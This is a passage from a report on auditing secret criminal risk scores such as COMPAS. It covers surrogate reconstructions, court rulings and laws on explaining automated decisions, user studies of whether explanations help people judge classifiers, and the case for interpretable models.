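points. If w is 1 and the shares are 50% and 30%, group membership appears to be worth 0.2 points. This figure correctly describes the average difference between otherwise similar members of the two groups. It would be a mistake to conclude that the formula uses group membership, or that changing a person's group would change their score.

Missing items can distort the other curves in the same way. Rudin and colleagues make this objection to both earlier reconstructions, and it may explain why the results for the youngest adults conflict. They appear low risk in the mimic model, but they have the highest age term in the reconstruction from the lowest scores. Both results could be right if 18- and 19-year-olds tend to have fewer points on the missing items, because the mimic model's curve combines the effect of age with the effects of missing items that vary with age.

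The method of Rudin and colleagues handles missing items better when estimating the age term, if its assumptions hold. They then predict the remainder from criminal history and race, using data with the same gaps as the other studies. They also cite a separate analysis by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), who searched all the models that approximate COMPAS about equally well for those that depend most and least on race. An auditor who publishes only one surrogate doesn't show how much this dependence varies between models.

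The most plausible reading of the evidence is that black defendants tended to get somewhat higher scores than white defendants of the same age and recorded history, and that at least part of the difference came from questions about work, education or drugs. None of the studies shows that the formula contains race, or how much each of those questions contributes.

### What the formula or fuller data could settle

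With the formula, an auditor could see whether the age term is curved and whether race is an input. With the defendants' answers as well, the auditor could recalculate every score and find how many points of the racial difference come from each item. The answers alone would still help a great deal, because a surrogate could then distinguish the effect of employment from that of race.

An auditor would need the formula, the data that staff entered and the original criminal records to explain the suspiciously low scores. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He later found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score, because he did not know how the program weighted that answer.

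Other parts of the dispute would remain even with complete information. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, because the black defendants were younger on average. The gap was larger for COMPAS. People can still disagree about whether the age rule is fair, even though everybody can read it.

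### Developments since 2020

In their March 2020 reply, Rudin and colleagues wrote that the developer was trying to make its model public under a patent, which they called "a big change". A patent would settle the age-term question only if it included the actual transformation and weights.

The argument over the 2016 audit has continued. In a 2024 statement listed on a CUNY course page, *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, equivant defends the instrument against what it calls misconceptions. Rodà (2025) re-examines both sides' arguments and evidence.

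Wikipedia lists New York, Wisconsin, California and Broward County among the places that have used COMPAS. Equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) described a software suite with modules for pretrial, jail, probation, prison and parole decisions. The scales can differ between these settings and between agencies. For example, Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes a pretrial scale that includes employment, history of drug abuse and time in the current neighbourhood. An auditor elsewhere would need to check which scale, questionnaire and norm group the agency used before applying any of the Broward County results.

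## What do courts and laws require of an explanation?

Outside researchers could not settle the dispute over COMPAS because the formula is secret, but a court can order the company to disclose it. In the United States, requests for disclosure fall under general rules on fair sentencing, the exchange of evidence and expert testimony. European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

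### Loomis and the right to accurate information

The best-known legal challenge to COMPAS is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales.

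The same report warned that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's record when ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not check the score's accuracy because the company keeps the calculation secret. The score described a group of people instead of him as an individual. It also took his sex into account.

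The court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions about his criminal history and the recorded answers. He could have corrected any wrong answers and used other information to argue that the scores were inaccurate.

This treats checking the inputs as a substitute for checking the calculation. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, found a mistake on his COMPAS form but could not show that it had changed his score. The 21 questions also covered only part of the input, since both recidivism scores use answers about work and education.

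The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and warn the judge that:

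- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or determines the scores, on the ground that COMPAS is proprietary;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
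- the developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Outside audits affected the decision mainly through the third warning. The court quoted ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. That finding did not depend on the regression ProPublica used as a surrogate model, and the opinion did not discuss the regression. The court also noted that Northpointe disputed the analysis, and said it could not judge the scientific reliability of any of the studies it cited.

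The decision entitles a defendant to warnings about the score but not to an explanation of it, so it creates no duty that a surrogate could satisfy. A defendant could still offer a surrogate to show that the score is wrong, and the rules of evidence would not exclude it because they do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin. But the surrogate might not change the sentence. The judge in Loomis's case said afterwards that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted that the scores had carried little or no weight. Because the decision requires judges to give independent reasons for a sentence, a judge who does so can also say that a wrong score did not affect it.

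Secrecy hurt both sides in the argument about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that the tool assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with a norm group of the same sex. A table of raw and final scores for both sexes could have shown whether the norm groups differed, and the formula would have shown whether sex affected the raw score. The court had neither, but it decided that either use of sex was acceptable because considering sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex.

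The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2017, so the decision binds only the courts of Wisconsin.

### What Northpointe had to disclose in New York

Five years later, in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered Northpointe to hand over part of the formula. The plaintiffs were serving life sentences for crimes they committed as juveniles. They claimed that New York's parole board relied on COMPAS without knowing how it treated youth, and that it sometimes counted youth against them. The board had denied parole three times to L'Mani Delima, a 26-year-old plaintiff, and COMPAS rated his risk of felony violence as high.

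In February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to produce two things:

- the norm group data, which the company also uses to build its models;
- the regression models for the general and violent recidivism scales.

These are the same two scales that researchers had tried to reconstruct from the Broward County records.

The plaintiffs chose Cynthia Rudin as their expert. Northpointe objected that giving its "most proprietary information" to such a prominent critic would threaten the company's existence. Rudin had said publicly that the company should be put out of business. The judge found her comments troubling but ruled that being a critic did not make her a competitor. Rudin had never worked for one of Northpointe's rivals, and she had agreed under oath to keep the material confidential.

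The judge then weighed the risk to the company against the plaintiffs' need. Northpointe's earlier disclosures confirmed that age was an input but did not reveal how much it counted. The plaintiffs' lawyers already had access to the models and could not understand them without an expert. In September 2021 the court therefore allowed Rudin to see the material, on strict terms:

- She had to receive it on paper, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had to return it at the end of the case.
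- She could not copy, scan, duplicate or "manipulate" it.
- She could discuss it only with the few people whom the court's orders allowed to see it, which did not include the plaintiffs.
- She had to destroy her notes afterwards.
- She could not use the information in any other project.

An expert can read the weights of a regression model from a sheet of paper, but judging whether the norm group data suit people convicted as children is a statistical task that would be very hard under a literal reading of the rule against scanning and manipulating the data. The terms also prevent Rudin from using what she learned to correct or confirm her published reconstruction, so the formula is still secret from everyone else.

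Her reconstruction had already addressed the disputed point. It suggested that both scores fall with age, most steeply among the young. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York listed her articles in a footnote as evidence that she had criticized the company, and noted that her attempts to uncover the algorithm had failed. It did not consider whether the plaintiffs could make their case with the reconstruction. The court thought they needed the company's own models to show how COMPAS weighs youth.

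The outcomes in Wisconsin and New York differ partly because the courts faced different legal questions. Loomis had to show that the Constitution forbids sentencing with a secret score. The New York plaintiffs only had to show that the models were relevant to their lawsuit and that their need for them outweighed the risk to the company. The New York order therefore does not establish that everyone with a COMPAS score is entitled to the formula.

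### Source code in DNA cases

Similar disputes arise over programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. These programs estimate how much more likely the sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if a stranger had. Courts have disagreed about whether the defence may see the source code.

In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the code of the DNA-analysis program TrueAllele because the defendant had not shown that he needed it to test the program's reliability. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court granted the defence access to the same program's code and development records under a protective order.

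In 2016, the judge in *United States v. Johnson*, a federal case in New York, ordered the city's laboratory to give a defence expert the code of its own DNA program. The expert reported that the program dropped some data from its calculations in ways users might not know about. The judge made the code public the following year, after ProPublica asked for it.

The expert found the hidden step by reading the program's actual logic. A surrogate could easily have missed it. If the program drops data only for certain kinds of sample, a surrogate fitted to ordinary samples may match its results closely without showing that step.

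### The proposed federal rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, including when the expert relies on an AI system. This leaves a gap when no expert testifies. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the culprit, and says no rule squarely prevents this (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*).

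The judges and lawyers who draft changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence proposed a new Rule 707, which would have extended the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the draft was open to public comment from August 2025 to February 2026 and that the drafters discussed the comments in May.

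Comments on the proposed rule were mixed. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases, while a few commenters saw no problem to solve yet. The US Department of Justice opposed the rule, predicting in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that it would "create problems where few problems currently exist".

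The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026 but did not put it out for comment again. It wanted technical experts to examine the new version at its autumn meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date* lists for October 15 in Boston. As of December 2026, no such rule is in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

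The revised draft is still worth examining, because it is a detailed statement of what US rule-makers might ask of an opaque system. A party offering AI evidence without an expert witness would have to establish that the evidence:

1. will help the judge or jury;
2. is based on sufficient facts or data;
3. is the product of reliable principles and methods;
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

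The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the evidence, even if the expert did not testify at trial. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof.

Under the committee's draft note, when nobody can explain a system, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing that it has a low error rate, for example through validation studies.

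A surrogate might help an expert explain the system, but it would not help with the second route, because its fidelity to the system does not show that the system has a low error rate or is reliable.

Under the note, the judge should also consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can use the system, for instance under a research licence, and whether they could reproduce or audit the output. The opposing party should receive information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thus treats an auditor's access as part of establishing reliability, and secrecy could count against the party relying on the system.

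Even if the rule took effect, it would not cover most uses of COMPAS. It applies to evidence at trial, and the federal rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply to bail, sentencing or probation decisions. State courts also have their own rules. A federal judge might therefore have to exclude an AI result that cannot be explained from a trial, but could still consider one when sentencing the same defendant.

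### Other work on standards in 2026

Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November. These rules would apply to civil cases, so they would not govern a risk score at a bail hearing. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), a final report published in October, covers criminal cases and makes recommendations. The commission advises on law reform, so its recommendations are not binding unless lawmakers, courts or agencies adopt them.

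In the United States, the Council on Criminal Justice, a research and policy organisation, has published a framework for agencies deciding whether to buy or use an AI tool. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, introduces three worked examples from September, one of which concerns AI tools that classify people in state prisons. The examples do not approve or reject any product. The same technology may raise different questions depending on its purpose, the people it affects, its data, the agency's legal obligations and its capacity for oversight. For the same reason, an agency should not reuse another agency's fidelity figure for a surrogate. The framework is guidance, so a defendant cannot use it to compel disclosure.

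### A right to an explanation in Europe

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated the customer's credit as inadequate. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

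The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its purpose is to let people contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that a company might instead tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

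That suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which describes the real classifier directly. A surrogate meets the readability requirement better than the formula does, but it must also describe what the company actually applied. Neither surrogate of the invented classifier does this for the 23-year-old, because the violent-charge rule gives the wrong rating and the additive model gives the right rating for the wrong reasons. A provider that explains its decisions with a surrogate would therefore need to show that the surrogate gives the right reasons for the person concerned, which high average fidelity cannot establish. The ruling sets no numerical standard for how closely an explanation must match what the company applied.

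The court also ruled that a company that considers the information a protected trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's right of access. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. As in the New York parole case, someone other than the affected person may see the secret material. But the European customer should still receive a readable explanation, while the New York plaintiffs are not allowed to discuss the models even with their own expert.

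An authority that can inspect the real logic could also test whether a provider's explanation is true. But Bordt and colleagues point out that a provider can choose whichever of many true explanations suits it best, and inspection would help less with that problem.

The ruling does not directly help people with a criminal risk score, because the GDPR does not apply when police, prosecutors and criminal courts process personal data for criminal justice purposes. A separate EU directive covers that processing, and its right of access does not include the logic of an automated decision.

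Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. These include systems for assessing creditworthiness and some systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in the GDPR, this right also applies when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

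Article 86 places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or a public authority, which may not have the formula. It does not require the organisation to obtain the formula or give an outside expert access. An authority might therefore use a surrogate to describe the system's role, and the article does not specify how closely the surrogate must match the system. An explanation that gave the wrong reason for the decision would be hard to call meaningful, but the article provides no test for detecting this.

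Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The proposal would delay the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a person who relies on it during any such delay may first have to argue that the classification already has legal effect.

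### Surrogates as evidence

No known court decision addresses whether a surrogate of a secret classifier is admissible as evidence. The closest precedent comes from employment law, where experts have long fitted regressions to employers' pay decisions to test whether race or sex affected them. These regressions are surrogates for human decisions. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a regression could help prove discrimination even though it left out some relevant factors. Missing factors normally affect how much weight the evidence deserves, not whether a court may admit it.

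By this standard, a court would not automatically exclude a surrogate of COMPAS for lacking data on work, education and drug use. But the company could argue that the missing items explain any racial difference, and the earlier reconstructions show how strong that objection would be. Also, a plaintiff in an employment case can use a regression to show that an employer paid two groups differently, but a defendant who wants to know why COMPAS gave a particular score needs evidence about one person.

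An expert who presented a surrogate at a federal trial would have to satisfy Rule 702. To show that the data were sufficient, the expert could report whether the surrogate was fitted to old records or to fresh queries. The method's reliability would depend on how well the surrogate performed on new cases and whether repeated runs gave the same answer. The hardest requirement is to apply the method reliably to the facts of the case, which would require the surrogate to be right about the individual defendant's rating and the reasons for it.

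A surrogate could be more useful earlier in a case, when a party asks for the formula. The New York plaintiffs had to show that the models were relevant to their claim about youth. A surrogate in which the score falls steeply with age would support such a request, even if it were too rough to prove what the formula contains.

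## Do explanations help people judge a classifier's decisions?

European law gives people an explanation so that they can contest a decision, and Wisconsin warns judges about a score's limits on the assumption that they will then treat it more carefully. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people judge a classifier. An explanation might lead people to more accurate decisions, help them notice the classifier's errors, or only raise their trust in it. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, someone who always follows a classifier that is right 70% of the time will be 70% accurate without noticing any of its errors.

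### Predicting reoffending and bail violations

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. In one task, the workers used ProPublica's COMPAS records to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In another, they used US Department of Justice records to predict whether defendants would violate the terms of pretrial release. Each task had 1,296 participants, who, after a short training, judged 20 defendants each.

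The classifier was a linear model with seven features. A static explanation coloured each feature by the direction in which it moved the prediction. An interactive explanation also listed the weights and let participants change a defendant's features to see how the prediction changed. Some participants saw explanations only during training, some also saw them while judging, and a control group saw none.

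Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy in either task. In the COMPAS task, the classifier was trained only on defendants aged 26 or over. In the control group, accuracy for defendants in that age range was 60.0% for people and 65.5% for the classifier, where guessing would score 50%. For younger defendants, accuracy fell to 54.5% for people and 56.1% for the classifier.

Participants who saw predictions and explanations while judging generally made more of the classifier's mistakes than the control group, which judged unaided. No group saw predictions without explanations, so the predictions alone may have caused this. Participants were more likely to call the interactive display useful than the static one, though it was no better at helping them reject wrong predictions.

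The interactive display may also have changed what participants paid attention to. In the COMPAS task, participants who had used it were more likely to name race and sex among the main influences on their own predictions, and less likely to name the seriousness of the charge. An auditor who sees that a classifier relies on race can report it, but these participants may have learned to rely on race themselves.

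Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, tested written explanations of a classifier that predicted reoffending with 62% accuracy. They asked GPT-4 to explain how each of a defendant's eight features might have led to the classifier's prediction. Among 150 participants, those who read these explanations, whether one at a time or all together, were no more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, and no better at judging when to follow it.

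The researchers then wrote a program to choose which texts to show. For each case, it combined the classifier's advice with an estimate of what a person would decide alone to get a target decision, then showed the texts most likely to move the reader towards that target. In a second experiment, this raised accuracy and reduced over-reliance (following the classifier when it is wrong).

GPT-4 had no access to the classifier's calculation, and Li and colleagues do not claim that the texts it wrote give the classifier's real reasons. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. The same program could presumably steer people towards a worse target, which is a risk if the provider chooses the target.

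### Bias warnings and an effect of sample size

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people in the US to grant or deny parole to candidates based on the COMPAS records. Participants decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with advice and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The advice was simulated and was right in exactly half the cases. The charts showed random numbers, so the study tests only how people react to a warning of bias.

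| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy between black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But they measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction, and such gaps are larger when a person makes fewer decisions. The last row shows the average gap for people who are right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's race. It falls about as much as the measured gap does. The researchers simulated their design beforehand and found that unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but this calculation suggests that the unequal numbers could account for the whole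 improvement. A repeat with equal numbers would show whether the charts made decisions fairer.

### Eight judges

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) worked with eight sitting judges in two US states whose courts use the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record to score, from 1 to 6, the risks of missing court and being arrested again. A local table converts the scores into recommended release conditions.

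The judges thought aloud as they decided whether to release fictional defendants. They could revise their decisions after seeing counterfactual explanations, which listed single changes to the facts that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient. Each session lasted about an hour and covered 4.4 cases on average.

At first the judges mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. Some revised their decisions because they thought the defendant now had another pending charge or one fewer missed hearing. Several were confused to find changes in both directions. When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges returned to their original decisions and ignored the counterfactuals. After four interviews, Yacoby and colleagues added a live lesson on what counterfactuals mean and how to use them. Nearly all of the next four judges could explain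 the idea correctly, but they behaved the same way.

The initial mistake is dangerous because a judge might detain someone over a conviction that does not exist. Ignoring the counterfactuals afterwards is easier to defend, because the 23-year-old does have a prior arrest, even if the rating would have been low without it.

A counterfactual can show that a tool is too sensitive to one fact. The researchers hoped the judges would notice this, but only one did, saying they would question the tool's calculation if a single change moved the recommendation several steps.

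### Asking questions in ordinary language

A fixed explanation may answer a question that the reader did not ask. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that lets users ask their own questions and follow them up. It works in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a query in a small formal language, with operations such as selecting a group, changing a feature, making a prediction or finding a counterfactual.
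2. A program runs the query on the classifier and the data.
3. The program puts the results into a prewritten sentence.

If the user asks "What if the 23-year-old had no prior arrest?", the query changes that feature and gets a new prediction, which is "low". The user can then ask "And for everyone under 25?", because the query language can refer to earlier questions.

This design helps keep the answers faithful to the classifier. The language model can produce only valid queries, and it does not write the answers, so it cannot make up a result. When a user asks which features matter, the program ranks them using LIME at four widths and Kernel SHAP. To compare the rankings, it adds random noise to the top feature in each, then to the top two, and so on up to half the features, and sums the average changes in the classifier's output. It reports the ranking from the method with the largest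 total, or from the more stable method if the totals are nearly equal.

The highest-scoring explanation may still be a poor one. With only three features, the test would change one at a time, so every method would score zero for the other 23-year-old because no single change affects that person's rating.

Translating users' questions into queries is another weak point. The best language model that Slack and colleagues tested produced exactly the intended query for 66.4% of 146 questions about the COMPAS data. It did so for 24.1% of questions that needed a combination of operations absent from its training examples. A wrong query can return a true answer to a different question, and the user may not notice. The prewritten sentence reduces this risk by stating which group and which change the answer covers. The language models tested were small and are now old, so current ones would probably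 translate better.

The researchers compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard, using a classifier that predicts diabetes. They asked 45 health workers and 13 machine-learning professionals five questions with each tool. The health workers answered 86% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 92% of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 75% and got 66% of those right. Overall, they got about 79% of the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. A typical question took 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. The professionals made no errors on the questions they answered with TalkToModel, but only 54% said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard in future.

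These are large gains, but participants answered questions about what the classifier does, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. They did not have to decide whether a prediction was right.

### Following the classifier's mistakes

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how explaining an AI's advice through dialogue affects people's decisions. The 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other four could also explore five types of explanation, each group through a different interface: a dashboard, a scripted dialogue, a scripted dialogue that returned to the participant's own reasons, or a free conversation with a GPT-4 system that chose the explanation method and wrote the answers.

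| Explanation | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Scripted dialogue | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Scripted dialogue about own reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| GPT-4 dialogue | 63% | 89% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. With explanations, people tended to accept more of the AI's correct advice and clearly accepted more of its wrong advice, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The last column is based on at most three AI errors per person, but the drop from 57% was significant for every type of explanation.

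The GPT-4 group spent the longest on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 22 for the group without explanations. It also did significantly worse than the other explanation groups at identifying the features that influenced the AI's decisions. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something because they received an explanation.

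On a trust questionnaire, people with the dashboard or the scripted dialogues rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but not as significantly more reliable. The GPT-4 group tended to report less trust than the other explanation groups, even though its members gave up their own right answers most often. The questionnaire alone would therefore not have revealed the worst over-reliance.

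*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, May 2026) reports preliminary results from a test of whether dialogue helps people find a model's faults. The researchers trained an additive model on too little data, so that it made systematic errors in predicting bicycle rentals. All 42 participants saw the model's curves and got feedback on 16 practice cases. Half could question a language model connected to the additive model, and the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers.

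Participants' own predictions on new cases were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model, so people can correct a faulty model under these conditions. But the dialogue group did no better than the other group. When asked where the model was most wrong, the dialogue group chose the right range 34% of the time and the other group 31%. Guessing would give 17%. Participants made only modest use of either kind of help. The experiment had no group without explanations, so the improvement over the model may have come from the feedback or from common sense about cycling.

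Other successors to TalkToModel include ECHO (2025), which connects a language model to external tools, and *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which uses conversation to correct readers who infer more from an explanation than it supports.

### When explanations have helped

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on spotting deceptive texts and finds that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The task may be part of the reason. In earlier studies of fake reviews cited by Liu and colleagues, people alone were right about 51% of the time and the AI about 87%. Anything that persuades people to follow such an AI will make them more accurate. The classifier in the COMPAS task was at most about six points better than people, so persuading people to follow it could improve their accuracy only slightly.

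Explanations may expose more errors when they include details that readers can check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) studied people who used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. Links to sources made them more likely to accept its right answers and less likely to accept its wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers have fewer such clues when they judge a risk score, because they can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend.

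### From crowd workers to courts and auditors

Liu and colleagues say that crowd workers are not representative of judges. Their participants typically spent nine minutes on the whole task, saw seven facts per defendant and were not responsible for the result. The judges in the Public Safety Assessment study had up to 26 years' experience on the bench and wanted details of the alleged offence that the tool does not use.

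Crowd workers and loan participants followed the AI too readily, but judges may also give it too little weight. Several judges said they paid little attention to the scores. Yacoby and colleagues cite field studies in which judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and responded to recommendations more harshly when the defendant was black. The amount of over-reliance in online experiments is therefore a poor guide to what happens in court. The judges' own accounts are not fully reliable either, since some who said they focused on the case details also described deferring to the recommendation. A study of eight judges deciding invented cases, with no comparison group, cannot show how often explanations change real decisions.

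None of these experiments tested defence lawyers, probation officers or professional auditors. An auditor's work is more like the lookup questions in the TalkToModel study than like a bail decision, so that study's gains in speed and accuracy are more likely to apply to auditors. Auditors also have time to check a suspicion with further queries. But experts can still have misplaced confidence, like the data scientists who chose between conflicting explanations by intuition. To test whether an explanation helps its own staff, a court or regulator could give them past cases that include known classifier errors and count how many errors they catch with and without the explanation.

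## Should such decisions use an interpretable model instead?

If explanations of an opaque classifier seldom help people judge its decisions, a court could use a classifier that people can read instead. Rudin argues for this in all high-stakes decisions, from three premises:

- If a surrogate always agreed with the classifier, people could use the surrogate and would not need the classifier.
- If a surrogate sometimes disagrees, some of its explanations are wrong, and nobody can rely on any one of them.
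- Interpretable models often predict as well as opaque ones, so an opaque model usually offers no gain in accuracy to make up for these problems.

Perfect agreement makes the invented classifier unnecessary. A two-question tree reproduces it exactly, and anyone who has the tree can rate a defendant without the provider. An exact copy of a large random forest, however, may be a tree too big to read. A surrogate can also match every rating without computing it the way the model does. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a surrogate could predict the ratings fairly well from race alone.

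Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" applies to surrogates, not to every kind of explanation. For example, the counterfactual explanation that the 23-year-old's rating would have been low without the prior arrest is true, even though it leaves out most of the rule. Rudin objects to such explanations because the smallest change that would alter the outcome differs from person to person, which makes them hard to combine with facts outside the database.

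When a surrogate agrees with the classifier 90% of the time, Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the classifier. A defendant who knows their own rating can at least check whether the surrogate gives the same one, though not whether it does so for the same reasons. Imperfect agreement does not by itself justify distrusting the classifier, because comparing its predictions with real outcomes can show that it predicts well even if every surrogate describes it badly. Much of the argument for using an interpretable model instead therefore depends on how well such models predict.

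### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main example is a list of rules that a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned from the Broward County records. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else, including a 23-year-old with one prior offence. CORELS balances error against length, as the formula for fitting a surrogate does, but it measures error against real outcomes. If the penalty for each rule is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when doing so reduces error by at least one percentage point. It found the best possible list for these data in under a minute. According to Rudin, the list and COMPAS have similar true and false positive rates in this county.

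A short rule list also gives staff fewer chances to make data-entry mistakes. Rudin calculates that if staff get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the share would be about 73%. But each recidivism score uses only 26 questionnaire items and two ages, so about 25% of scores would be affected by an error. For the rule list, which uses three facts, the share would be 3%.

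### Risk scores in Florida and Kentucky

Researchers often compare risk scores by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of reoffenders correctly flagged against the share of other people wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

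In the invented data, people with four of the combinations reoffend and people with the other four do not, which makes 16 pairs. The classifier orders six pairs correctly and two incorrectly, and ties on eight. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is (6 + 4)/16, or 0.625.

Wang, Han and colleagues (*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, 2022) compared models on 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky. They predicted six types of reoffending over six months and two years, and tested each model on people left out of its training data. The table shows the AUC for any new crime within two years.

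| Model | What a reader sees | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | nothing readable | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Logistic regression | a long list of weights | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Explainable boosting machine | a graph for each feature and some pairs | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| RiskSLIM | a short points table | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Public Safety Assessment | a published points table | 0.605 | 0.711 |
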